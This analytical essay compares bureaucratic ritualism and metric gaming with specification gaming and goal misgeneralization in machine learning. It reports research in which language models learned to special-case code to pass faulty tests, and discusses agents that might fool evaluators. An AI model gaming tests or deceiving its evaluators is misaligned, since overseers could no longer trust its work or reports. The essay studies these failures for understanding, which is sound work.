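The French sociologist Michel Crozier described that pressure more specifically in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, drawing on his studies of two French public bodies, which he called the Clerical Agency and the Industrial Monopoly. He accepted that empirical work by Peter Blau and other American sociologists had confirmed Merton's views, but he thought Merton's explanation was too one-sided. In his view, the ritualistic clerk of earlier times followed instructions to the letter partly because of trained incapacity, but also to protect himself from harsh treatment if he made an error. Crozier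 saw something similar in the Clerical Agency, where supervisors preferred inadequate routine decisions to hostile relationships and the risk of failure.

Crozier also pointed to peer pressure among employees. In the two organizations, staff moved between the main categories by competitive examination and advanced within each category largely by seniority. Neither process depended on how well they had done their work. An employee's prospects therefore depended heavily on the group's bargaining power, and the group bargained better if its members treated their own part of the work as an end in itself. Crozier concluded that ritualism was an asset to these employees, but would be a liability in an organization where people got ahead by joining other groups and showing that they understood the organization's larger goals.

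Crozier argued that detailed rules are not enough to produce ritualists, since many large private organizations also regulate tasks in petty detail without important effects on ritualism. He gave no figures for this comparison, and he acknowledged that his own data were specifically French.

Crozier's case studies also show that rewarding compliance does not reliably produce ritualists. The Industrial Monopoly enforced its rules even more strictly than the Clerical Agency, yet most of its lower supervisors were what Merton would call retreatists. They were little involved in their work, rarely held strong opinions and took no pride in their bureaucratic duties. The Clerical Agency had a few zealous conformists, mostly people who could expect promotion to higher posts. They concentrated on productivity and quality per head, which the agency measured, and paid less attention to ritual. Incentives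 seem to have influenced what these officials cared about, though Crozier did not accuse the zealous ones of gaming the figures.

Crozier's evidence also creates a problem for the cross-cutting view. He called ritualism a "rational response" in which officials conform to what others expect of them. A clerk who follows a rule to avoid blame values their own safety and may not care about the rule. If such a clerk is a ritualist, ritualism cannot be defined by what the official values.

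People who know what the rules are for can even follow them deliberately to obstruct work. French public employees repeatedly used the *grève du zèle*, a strike in which they slowed or paralysed the work by observing every requirement to the letter. The strike showed management that the rules could not take care of everything and that it had to bargain for the workers' support. Merton described a similar tactic against elected officials who try to dominate their staff. The bureaucrats bring such an official more documents than he can sign, let alone read.

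A defender of the cross-cutting view could reserve the word "ritualism" for sincere attachment to rules, which would exclude Crozier's self-protective clerk. The top left cell would still contain some cases, because Merton thought career incentives shape officials' feelings as well as their conduct. An official might at first follow the rules to secure a pension and later come to believe in them.

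### Gaming after correct feedback

The other disputed cell requires gaming without a flawed reward. Task gaming might fill it, but misspecified-reward exploitation cannot, because it is by definition behaviour that a flawed reward strengthened. Each kind of gaming can occur without the other. A chatbot may learn to flatter people because human raters scored flattery highly, without cheating on any task the raters set. A coding model might cheat on its tests even though nobody ever rewarded it for cheating.

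In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner tried to produce the second kind of model to find out whether a model could learn to cheat without a flawed reward. Many people assume that a model that cheats in use must have been rewarded for similar cheating in training. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had offered that explanation for cheating by leading models, and the researchers agreed that it was likely in those cases.

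They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems together with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would therefore fail a test. To pass them all, the model had to add a special case that returned the wrong answer the test expected. The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers added an instruction telling the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and warning that it would not be rewarded otherwise. With this instruction, the model cheated 28% of the time.
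2. They sampled ten solutions to each problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining cheats. Another language model judged the solutions, and the researchers also checked them by hand, catching two or three cheats that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, all with honest final answers.
3. They trained the model on these examples without the instruction that had encouraged cheating. They called this "re-contextualization", because the model learned from answers it had written under a different prompt.

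The trained model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same type. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, the same honest examples made the model cheat less.

The likely cause is the model's reasoning before each answer, which was also part of the training data. In half of the reasoning passages the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it identified a test as incorrect. In one problem, the model had to find the smallest of three numbers, but a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the mistake and considered adding a workaround, then wrote a correct program. Judged by its answer, this was a perfect training example, but the reasoning also gave the model practice in thinking about how to get past a faulty test.

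A benefits office could make the same mistake by praising trainees for every correct decision, even when their notes are full of ideas for getting files past the auditor. The trainees would get a lot of practice thinking about cheating, although they would never have been rewarded for doing it.

The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 examples to check whether the examples carried a hidden signal that only the model that wrote them could pick up. Cheating increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. In every model, removing the instruction led to more cheating than leaving it in. A hidden signal therefore cannot explain the whole effect, though it may have contributed to the particularly strong result in GPT-4o-mini.

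Azarbal and colleagues reported that training on honest answers without the instruction to cheat produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on answers that were all cheats. A commenter objected that the ordinary training had kept the instruction, so the model may have learned to cheat only when told to. That objection weakens the comparison but not the main result. More importantly, the researchers did not train a model on the answers alone, which would have shown how much of the effect depended on the reasoning. They agreed that this test would be valuable.

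The experiment shows that task gaming can increase without any reward for cheating, at least in one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers said this mechanism was almost certainly not the cause of cheating in current leading models.

The experiment is also not a standard case of goal misgeneralization, because the researchers drew the training and test problems from the same distribution, whereas in CoinRun the coin moved between training and testing. The cell in the table requires only an error in generalization, so the experiment can still belong there if "correct feedback" means approving honest answers and rejecting cheats. If correct feedback must also reject bad reasons for good answers, the feedback was flawed from the start, and the experiment belongs in the column for errors in the reward.

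### Deciding where the error entered

The clerk example has a similar difficulty because it depends on supervisors under compliance pay having reviewed exceptional claims and rewarded the refusals. If they had reviewed only ordinary claims, as the supervisors under outcome pay did, both clerks would have received the same points for the same decisions throughout their training. The two pay schemes would differ only in the points they would award for exceptional claims, which nobody had yet reviewed.

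Researchers disagree about whether that difference matters. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Richard Ngo suggests sorting failures by their main cause, either incorrect training rewards or the system's inductive biases, the factors that make it generalize one way rather than another. If no more training happens in the new situation, it does not matter how the original reward function would score the behaviour there. By Ngo's standard, both clerks have a generalization problem, because all the points they received were correct.

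Evan Hubinger, who led the paper on mesa-optimizers, has proposed a definition that leads to a different conclusion. Under it, an objective is outer aligned if every model that is optimal for it, given perfect optimization and unlimited data, is aligned. A clerk who was optimal under compliance pay would refuse all ten exceptional claims, so the pay scheme would be at fault whatever the supervisors reviewed. The scoring test used by Langosco and colleagues leads to the same conclusion, since the clerk would earn 100 points.

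An experiment by Langosco and colleagues raises the same question. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then had it choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving aside those in which it got stuck in a corner or had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization if the agent was meant to collect lines. If they had wanted it to collect yellow things, the same behavior would have been a success. The rewards for reaching yellow lines were consistent with both goals, so they did not show which one the designers wanted.

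*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* recommends deciding in advance what the reward function and the training process are each responsible for. Its example is a narrow AI system that should not kidnap people. It seems strange to require the designers to mention kidnapping in the reward, or to provide training data about it, because one expects the system to learn such things without being told. An office could similarly decide that its pay scheme must cover every kind of claim, or that training should teach clerks what to do when a house burns down. That decision would settle whether the pay scheme or the training is to blame for a failure, but another office could reasonably decide otherwise.

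Some errors of generalization occur inside the reward itself. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* considers developers who have a perfect reward signal that is too expensive to use throughout training. They use it to train a reward model, which then scores the agent. The agent may exploit the mistakes this model makes in unfamiliar situations. In the benefits office, an excellent inspector who is too busy to check every claim might train an assistant on ordinary ones. If the assistant concludes that a claim without a bill should always be refused, the clerk will earn 100 points from the assistant but would have earned 90 from the inspector. The clerk's score points to a flawed reward, but the flaw arose because the assistant generalized badly.

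An agent can also contain more than one mistaken version of a correct reward. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching a coin. It had an "actor", which chose its moves, and a "critic", which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. When Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's estimates for 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and in the test with a permeable wall they peaked just before the agent passed through it. The critic assigned high value to the wall, but the actor kept running to the right.

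*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al.) observes that flawed rewards and bad generalization can also combine in a single agent. Suppose, under compliance pay, the rulebook accepts a fire brigade's report in place of a utility bill. Four of the ten exceptional applicants have such a report, but no similar claim came up in training, and the clerk refuses all ten. The clerk loses four points for disregarding the exception and earns six for refusing people whom the rulebook wrongly excludes. The score is 96, although only 90 applicants got the right result. Six of the ten errors come from the reward and four from the clerk's generalization. The errors can be counted separately here only because the office has a written rule for every claim.

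### Criticisms of the machine-learning distinction

Alex Turner, a co-author of the perfect-labels experiment, rejects the idea that a reward should express the designer's goal. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner compares a loss function to a chisel. It shapes the network during training, and it does not have to resemble the intended result any more than a chisel has to look like the statue. For example, a dog trainer may give a dog a treat for lifting its front paws as a step towards teaching it to stand on its hind legs. The treat does not need to represent the trainer's goal to help teach the dog.

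Turner also argues that a reward function affects a network only through the updates it causes. Overwriting the reward function between updates and then restoring it would not change the trained network. If that is right, two clerks who received the same points in training were shaped the same way, and the rest of the pay scheme had no effect on them. Hubinger's definition would still classify the pay schemes differently, but the classification would not help explain either clerk's behavior.

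Turner's other objection is that if training succeeded in making an agent care only about evaluations of how many diamonds it will make, the agent would have a reason to look for plans that fool the evaluator. An agent that cared about the diamonds themselves would have no such reason. Similarly, a clerk in the benefits office who cared only about scoring well under the pay scheme would be a metric gamer whenever the scheme could be fooled.

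Turner argues that human values come from failures of inner alignment. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade is acting on values that earlier rewards helped to form, not trying to obtain whatever the brain's reward system responds to. A clerk under compliance pay might likewise come to care about the claimants and make exceptions for all ten people without a bill. That clerk would score 90 and get all 100 claims right. This is a failure of inner alignment relative to the pay scheme, but the clerk serves the office's purpose better than one who scores 100.

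Hubinger has conceded part of the criticism. In a passage that Turner quotes, Hubinger says the biggest mistake in the terminology was to assume that developers would first look for a loss function that matches their intentions and then try to get a model that pursues it. Paul Christiano, who has used the terms mainly to describe a two-step strategy, also doubts that one can generally label one part of a system outer alignment and another inner alignment.

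Turner also concedes that in chess, where a program can tell exactly who has won, it is fine to reward winning and think of the agent as optimized for that reward. The same reasoning applies to CoastRunners and CoinRun, the standard examples of the machine-learning distinction. Their rewards are computer programs, so researchers can work out what they would award for any move, including moves that never occurred in training. Supervisors who judge claims one at a time don't provide a rule that definite. The two-by-two table is therefore better justified for video games than for offices or for language models trained on human judgments.

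In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Nate Soares describes two AI systems that both seem to be trying to make people happy during training. The first pursues a distorted concept of happiness, and when it becomes powerful it locks people in cells and fills them with opiates. The second has a mixture of unrelated goals, such as acquiring energy and memory, which happened to balance out in training in a way that made people happy. Soares thinks "misgeneralization" is a misleading word for both cases, and more so for the second. Evolution selected primates for genetic fitness, but when they became clever enough to invent condoms, they weren't extending a concept of fitness incorrectly, because they had never been pursuing one.

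One of the researchers behind the CoinRun paper replied that the system with the distorted concept is a case of misspecification, because it still does well on the training objective, and that only the system with the mixture of goals has misgeneralized. The researcher also admitted that the paper's definition is flawed in many ways, partly because it is "generally sketchy to extend the reward function beyond the training distribution". When supervisors have seen only ordinary claims, the distinction between the two pay schemes depends on extending the reward function in this way.

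Steven Byrnes defended the term "misgeneralization" on different grounds. He uses "generalization" to mean only that an agent receives updates in some situations and then acts in others. The "mis" means that the result is wrong by the programmer's standards, not that the agent misapplied a concept of its own. Another commenter replied that the word still suggests there is one natural, correct way to generalize. The commenter proposed "malgeneralization" instead, but worried that people might take it to mean malicious generalization.

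Officials, too, may never have had the goal they fail to serve. Merton described goal displacement as something that happens to people who once cared about the organization's aims. But a clerk might learn the rules without ever caring about those aims, much as Soares's primates never cared about genetic fitness. This clerk and one who used to care could both be trained correctly on ordinary claims and then refuse the same ten people, and "goal misgeneralization" in Byrnes's sense would apply to both.

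## The view that all four are one failure of proxies

Ritualism, metric gaming, goal misgeneralization and specification gaming all involve a proxy that diverges from its purpose. On the unified view, this shared structure matters more than their differences. The clerk who insists on a utility bill, the clerk who closes files unread, the agent that runs past the coin and the boat that circles would be four examples of one mechanism, and there would be little reason to sort them into pairs or a two-by-two table.

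### Proxy failure

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue for such a mechanism across biology, economics, bureaucracy and machine learning. They begin in Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials paid a reward for every dead rat. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid for tails instead. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but people soon noticed rats without tails in the city, perhaps because the catchers had left them alive to breed. Some residents began farming rats. When the officials stopped paying, the farmers released their now worthless rats, and the city had more rats than ever.

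John and colleagues describe cases like this in terms of a regulator, a goal, agents and a proxy. The regulator usually cannot observe its goal directly, so it rewards or selects the agents according to the proxy. In Hanoi the regulator was the colonial government, the goal was fewer rats, the agents were the residents and the proxy was the number of tails. John and colleagues argue that whenever a regulator rewards or selects agents by an imperfect proxy, a pressure arises that tends to make the proxy a worse approximation of the goal. They call the result "proxy failure", a term that, like "market failure", covers partial failures.

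They give two conditions for the pressure to arise:

1. The regulator's feedback depends on the proxy and has consequences for the agents.
2. The system is complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that do not serve the goal.

Farming rats was one of those ways. The paper predicts that more complex systems will contain more of them, but acknowledges that nobody has rigorously tested this. It also says it is unclear what a formal model of the whole mechanism would look like.

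The pressure does not always lead to failure. Some proxies have such a tight causal link to the goal that agents cannot fake them. Competition can also make a bad proxy harmful to the regulator that uses it. A company whose sales targets ruin its profits may go bankrupt, so its managers have a reason to fix the targets. John and colleagues expect proxy failure to last longer where regulators face few such constraints, as in some public institutions.

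### Goal displacement and machine learning as cases

John and colleagues list goal displacement in bureaucracies as a case of proxy failure, citing Merton. They treat higher-level bureaucrats as the regulator, lower-level bureaucrats as the agents, and an "instrumental value" as the proxy. They also include machine learning, but there the "agents" are the possible strategies or outcomes an algorithm selects among.

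Strategies can count as agents because the theory does not require intention. Some marsupials give birth to more young than the mother has teats, and the newborns race to reach one. An observer once counted 18 newborn opossums competing for 13 teats. Speed acts as a proxy for an infant's health. Marsupials are now born with exceptionally strong forearms, and a weak infant with strong forearms can beat a healthier rival without planning to. John and colleagues regard reinforcement as a similar process, since it makes behaviours more or less common according to their consequences. The circling boat fits this description well.

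In a published commentary, the theoretical biologist Jonathan Bartlett objected that the article equates two opposed meanings of "selection". People select an action because they have its result in mind, whereas natural selection eliminates whatever does not work at present. The authors replied that they meant only a "functional equivalence", which explains why proxies can fail in both settings. That is a reasonable defence of the general mechanism, but it means the theory treats a clerk who plans ahead for Friday's report the same as a boat that stumbled on a high-scoring circle.

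Merton's ritualist is harder to fit into this view. The feedback condition requires agents to gain or lose according to the proxy, but the clerk who turned away the woman without a utility bill gained nothing by refusing her. Merton attributed such behaviour to excessive discipline rather than the pursuit of a score.

In their reply to the commentaries, John and colleagues compare goal displacement to what another commentator, Milind Watve, calls a "predatory proxy", which replaces the goal and becomes a goal in its own right. Ritualism might then be a late stage of metric gaming, reached when people have chased a figure for so long that they forget why it mattered. But Watve was describing academic institutions that have no independent view of scientific progress and treat publications and funding as success. The institution, as regulator, has lost the goal in his example, whereas in Merton's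 account the official loses it.

### Whether a rule can be a proxy

Bruce Burns, a psychologist, argued in another commentary that a simple rule could be a proxy. In one of his examples, a hospital tells doctors to choose a treatment for heart attack patients by asking at most three yes-or-no questions, about rapid heartbeat, age and blood pressure. The rule will sometimes give the wrong answer. But unlike the reward for rat tails, it does not get worse with use, and Burns suggests that this is because doctors and hospitals want much the same thing. The utility-bill rule does not get worse with use either. Even on the day the office introduced it, it would have failed a woman whose house had burned down.

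Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers raised a different problem, which is that people sometimes misunderstand a request on purpose. In their example, a child watching videos on a tablet is told it is time to put the tablet down. The child puts it down on a table and keeps watching. The parent's meaning was clear, and the child was not trying to maximize a number. French public employees did something similar when they slowed work by following every rule to the letter. Ullman and Bridgers accept the theory but want to expand it to cover such cases.

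The authors were unsure about both suggestions and thought that including them might make their theory too imprecise. They prefer to define a proxy as a scalar, a single quantity that can be higher or lower, because this connects their theory to the mathematics of optimization. This definition leaves out a large part of ritualism. The number of an office's files that contain a utility bill is a scalar, but a clerk who asks an applicant for one is applying a yes-or-no rule. If rules cannot be proxies, Merton's officials no longer seem to belong on the list of cases.

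Other commentaries led John and colleagues to divide proxy failure into two types. In "closed" failure, the proxy gets worse because someone or something is optimizing it. In "open" failure, the proxy is poor for reasons unrelated to optimization. The original theory covered only closed failure.

This distinction separates the two clerks. Closing files unread makes the count of closed files a worse guide to the work done, but refusing the woman leaves utility bills as good a proof of address as before. The authors add that the two types can call for opposite responses, since relying more on the proxy may help in an open failure but tends to make a closed one worse. Their defence of a single mechanism therefore ends with a division close to the one between ritualism and metric gaming.

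### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant also group many cases under one heading, but they keep the causes separate. They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four variants.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a measure M is the true goal G plus a random error:

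M = G + error

Whenever M measures G inexactly, choosing the highest values of M also selects for errors that raise the score. If G and the error both follow a bell curve with the same spread, offices that score four points above average on M will, on average, be only two points above average on G.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. One of the simple models has a threshold, *a*:

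G = M + *x* when M is at most *a*

G = M + *y* when M is above *a*

Someone who had studied only cases below the threshold would know the relationship perfectly there and be wrong about everything above it.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. A planner might use a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, but enough windmills in one area will change the wind. Similarly, a teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the measure without affecting what the pupils have learned.

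In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals causes the collapse. The usual example is a possibly invented story about colonial India, where a reward for dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

The file-closing clerk is a case of adversarial Goodhart. The target gave the clerk a reason to raise the count, and the clerk found a way to do so that the office had not considered. The boat fits extremal Goodhart better, because training pushed the score into a range the boat could reach only by circling, where points no longer measured progress in the race.

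In extremal Goodhart, the optimization itself moves things into an unfamiliar range. The case of the clerk who refused the woman also looks extremal, because she was outside the ordinary range of applicants, but a fire had put her there. In CoinRun, the researchers caused the shift by moving the coin.

| Case | Closest variant | What separated the proxy from the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Closing files unread | Adversarial | The clerk's response to the target |
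| Circling in the boat race | Extremal | Training for a higher score |
| Refusing the applicant without a bill | Extremal, in part | A house fire |
| Running past the coin | Extremal, in part | The researchers moving the coin |

Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, neither the refusal nor the run past the coin is strictly a Goodhart effect, because optimization did not cause the proxy to separate from the goal. The definition therefore divides the cases the same way the one-to-one match does.

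John and colleagues argue that all four variants fit their own mechanism, and they describe the causal and adversarial variants as functionally equivalent. A regulator who damages a measure by accident and an employee who corrupts it on purpose do have the same effect on the statistics, but managers would still want to know whether the damage was deliberate.

### When maximizing a proxy does harm

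The mathematics of proxies gives the unified view its most precise support. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, asks when maximizing a proxy makes things worse by the true standard, and works through an example with two good things, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). True value is their sum:

true value = *x* + *y*

Resources are limited, so not every combination is possible:

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with *x* and *y* both at least 0

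Each extra unit of happiness or beauty takes twice the resources of the one before. The best achievable combination therefore has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, for a true value of about 6.64.

Suppose that beauty is too hard to measure, so an optimizer maximizes *x* alone. It starts from (3, 3), where the true value is 6. That point uses only 16 of the 20 units of resources, so the optimizer can at first increase *x* without reducing *y*. Once it uses all 20, it can increase *x* only by reducing *y*.

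| Beauty (*y*) | Highest affordable happiness (*x*) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every step, but true value rises from 6 to 6.58 and then falls to 4.25, a net loss of 1.75. If the optimizer had started from (2, 2), where true value is 4, it would have finished at the same point with a net gain of 0.25.

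Neth takes the general model from a 2020 paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. They proved that if an optimizer settles on a state that maximizes the proxy, every feature the proxy leaves out will be at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the optimizer could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes, and get a higher score, so the state would not be the maximum.

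This does not yet prove that maximizing the proxy does harm, since the omitted features might not matter much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of true value, the states that reach it with the available resources form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that nobody can keep going in one direction without running out of resources or falling below that level. When the condition holds, maximizing the proxy will push true value below any given level, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough. If beauty could drop to −10 in Neth's example, the optimizer would finish with a true value of about −5.7.

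Neth concludes that Compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it holds in the example, yet an optimizer that starts from (2, 2) still ends with more true value than it started with, because beauty cannot fall below zero. It is too strong because it rules out any measure of true value that has a lowest possible level. Mapping *x* + *y* onto a scale from 0 to 1 that keeps the states in the same order violates Compactness, but the optimizer still goes wrong in the same way.

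Neth replaces it with two conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every state with the highest possible true value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then cannot lead to the best state.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its minimum at the start, and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing.

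Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, because the best state includes some beauty. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2), so it correctly separates the loss from the gain. In an office that rewards only speed, Actual Balance would mean that the clerks now take some care over their files, and that no amount of extra speed could make up for reducing that care to the minimum.

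These results concern the long run, and Neth notes that they do not show how soon the harm will arrive. They also assume an optimizer that always wants more of the proxy. That assumption fits the file-closing clerk, who wanted more closed files at least until the count reached forty, but not the clerk who wants one utility bill from each applicant and has no use for a second.

### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

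Neth's example involves no uncertainty. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study measures with random errors. Like Manheim and Garrabrant, they treat the measure as the goal plus an error, and for most of their results they assume the error is independent of the goal. They ask how well the measure tracks the goal among the highest-scoring options.

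They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong one, under which it harms the goal. Which one applies depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. When the goal and the error both follow a bell curve, large errors are rare, and the correlation between measure and goal among the top scores shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. When the goal varies evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, which has a somewhat thicker tail, the goal improves for a while as the measure rises and then stops improving. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, an exceptional score is more likely to come from an exceptional error than from exceptional merit, and the correlation among the top scores becomes negative.

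When errors have thick tails, the researchers suggest that a measure with a 0.9 correlation to the goal may not be safe for choosing anything narrower than about the top half of the options. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If errors instead follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.99 is enough to pick out the top one in 50 billion, by the researchers' rough formula.

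Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They add a "benign" form, in which the measure becomes uninformative among the top scores but the goal keeps improving. This happens when the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more.

Their other case is less reassuring. Large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and as the measure rises the expected value of the goal falls towards zero, its minimum. For options that score above a high threshold *m*, the expected goal is approximately:

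(η / *m*)ᵇ⁻¹

Here η is the smallest possible error, and a larger *b* means a thinner tail. When *m* is 100 times η, the expected goal is about 1/10,000 if *b* is 3 and about 1/1,000,000 if *b* is 4. The thinner tail lowers the expected goal more, which is the opposite of what the results for independent errors would suggest.

Metric gaming probably produces errors of this dependent kind. Clerks who spend time inventing entries have less time for claims, so the largest errors will tend to come from the clerks who do the least useful work. False entries can also be as large as the clerk dares to make them, whereas honest miscounts are usually small. This reasoning does not apply to the ritualist, who reports every case accurately and is not competing for a high score.

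### Proxies that nobody chose

In all of these results, someone fixes the proxy before optimization begins. CoinRun's designers also fixed one, but it matched their purpose. The agent learned a different proxy, "go right", which nobody had chosen.

A defender of the unified view can describe the experiment differently, with the training algorithm as the regulator and all the policies it might produce as the agents. The goal is to earn reward in every level the system could meet, and the proxy is the reward earned in the training levels. The proxy is imperfect because a policy that runs right scores as well on it as one that fetches the coin. John and colleagues observe that an AI system's proxy can reflect only its training environment, while the possible future environments are endless, which is consistent with this reading. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe overfitting in a similar way. An overfitted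 model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data, and they treat the score on the training data as the measure and the score on new data as the goal.

"Selection" can therefore be broadened to cover CoinRun, but it then explains less. The two policies earned the same reward, so selection could not have favoured either. Going right was apparently easier to learn, which is a fact about the learner and not about the pressure on the proxy. Further training did not separate the coin from the right-hand wall either. John and colleagues say that random changes in the environment can separate a proxy from its goal, and that optimization makes this more likely. Only the point about random changes applies to CoinRun.

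The ritualist is in a similar position. Somebody at the benefits office chose to require a utility bill as proof of address, without anyone deciding that the clerk should value the rule for its own sake.

Merging the four failures would also hide where to look for the fault. Designers who knew only that a proxy had failed might examine the reward. That would be right for the boat race, but in CoinRun they would find nothing wrong with the reward. Moving the coin in a few of CoinRun's training levels helped. New courses would not fix the boat's behavior if they contained the same reappearing blocks and awarded the same points.

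Offices face the same problem. In the economic models that John and colleagues review, the best incentives are weaker when employees can distort a measure, which may be why so many companies pay fixed wages. A smaller bonus for closed files would give the file-closing clerk less reason to skip reading them, but it wouldn't affect the clerk who refused the woman, because that clerk wasn't earning a bonus.

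## The view that machine learning has no term for ritualism

On a fourth view, the clerk who refused the woman has been hard to classify because machine-learning researchers have no name for her kind of failure. Lalitha (2026), in *When the Means Become the End*, argues that language models show the failure Merton described, and proposes calling it "instrumental-terminal goal inversion". The paper is a draft proposal with no results, and it lists Claude, Anthropic's language model, as co-author. According to the authorship note, Lalitha noticed the failure, while Claude searched the literature, proposed the main hypothesis and drafted the text.

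### Instrumental-terminal goal inversion

Lalitha gives the example of a researcher who asks a language model to write up a paper's relevance for a lab log. The model returns four sections with headers, accurate claims, proper citations and a note on limitations. But the entry fails its purpose, which was to let somebody reconstruct six months later why the paper mattered.

In the definition, a prompt contains a terminal goal, G, and a set of constraints meant to serve it, C = {c₁, c₂, …, cₙ}. Inversion occurs when the output satisfies C but fails to serve G because the model treated satisfying C as enough. Lalitha gives five conditions:

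1. The prompt states the goal.
2. The prompt sets explicit constraints, such as sections, length or a schema (a fixed pattern of fields).
3. The output satisfies all or most of the constraints.
4. A reader who has only the output cannot do what the goal required.
5. The failure does not come from factual error, invented content or a misunderstanding of the task.

A supervisor at the benefits office might ask for a note on every refused claim so that a colleague can handle the appeal, and require each note to have four headings and 200 words. A clerk could fill in all four headings accurately without explaining why the claim was refused.

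Lalitha considers this failure "structurally identical" to Merton's goal displacement and distinct from both machine-learning terms. On this account, it is not specification gaming, because the user stated the goal and the model is not exploiting a reward, nor is it goal misgeneralization, because the task is ordinary and involves no distribution shift.

The lab log may not meet the first condition. Lalitha describes the request as one for the paper's relevance and mentions the reader six months later only when explaining what a log is for. The argument about specification gaming also overlooks cases where the user has stated the goal. A model asked to fix a faulty program is still gaming the task if it writes code only to pass the tests.

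Lalitha's main hypothesis is that inversion becomes more likely as constraints become more numerous and specific. If the goal stays equally clear, then:

P(goal served | *n* + 1 constraints) < P(goal served | *n* constraints)

People supposedly show the opposite pattern, because a template lets them concentrate on content instead of format. The evidence is weak for both models and people. For models, Lalitha relies on a 2023 experiment in web navigation. On long tasks, a system that interpreted the page and chose its next action in a single prompt scored 7.4, while one that split the two jobs scored 38.2. That experiment varied how much work was put into one prompt, not how many format rules the prompt contained. The research cited on people concerns how often they act on their intentions, which has little to do with templates.

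The proposed experiment would test the hypothesis directly, using three kinds of prompt:

| Condition | Contents of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Thin | The goal only |
| Moderate | The goal, suggested sections and an approximate length |
| Dense | The goal, required headers, word limits and mandatory elements |

Models and people would do the same tasks, such as summarizing a paper so that a reader can decide whether to read it. The experimenters would then test whether readers could decide from the summary alone. Lalitha predicts that people will serve the goal better under the dense condition than under the thin one, and that models will serve it worse. Longer outputs and harder tasks could produce a similar result without any inversion, so the experiment would have to control for both.

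### Whether ritualism is a choice

Lalitha contrasts the model with the bureaucrat, who "has other options and selects rule compliance". In this account, metric gaming is strategic and ritualism is chosen, but the model's failure is neither.

Merton's text does not support the claim about ritualism. He wrote that the official's inadequacies "clearly derive from structural sources" and that members of the group seldom fully realize them. He also thought it "much too facile" to explain officials' resistance to change by vested interests alone, and gave more weight to a pride of craft that he called nonlogical. Crozier's clerk, who follows the rules to avoid blame, is a better example of someone choosing compliance.

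A language model's weights do not change while it answers a prompt. The prompt supplies the template, but any general tendency to treat a completed template as a completed task must come from training. Lalitha presents this inversion as happening at inference time rather than during training, but also suggests a training origin by referring to training that rewards well-formed documents. That origin would make language models more like bureaucrats, since both would have acquired the habit from whatever shaped them.

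The existing terms apply again once we consider how the model was trained. If human raters gave high scores to tidy but useless logs, the habit is misspecified-reward exploitation. If they rewarded only useful logs, and those were nearly always tidy, the model may have learned "be tidy" from correct feedback, much as the CoinRun agent learned to go right. That would be goal misgeneralization. The request for a log may look ordinary but differ from the training examples because a tidy log is no longer reliably useful.

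A new term could still be useful when nobody knows how a model acquired the habit. "Task gaming" already applies whatever the cause, but it refers to cheating, and the model that filled in the log didn't break any instructions or fake anything. Machine learning arguably lacks a word for honest compliance that fails to serve a stated purpose, which is a narrower gap than the one Lalitha describes.

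### Experiments with added constraints

Several experiments from 2026 bear on the hypothesis about constraints, although none uses Lalitha's design. The closest is by Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. They gave language models problems in mathematics, programming and question answering, and kept only those that each model solved. From each correct answer they extracted five constraints that the answer already met, concerning its length, keywords, style, method and structure. They then added these to the original question and asked it again. Their measure is:

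SustainScore = problems still solved with the constraints ÷ problems solved without them

A perfect score was possible because the model had already produced an answer that met every constraint. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the 21 models, averaged 91.4%. GPT-4.1 mini followed instructions well on a standard test but kept only 50.8% of its programming successes.

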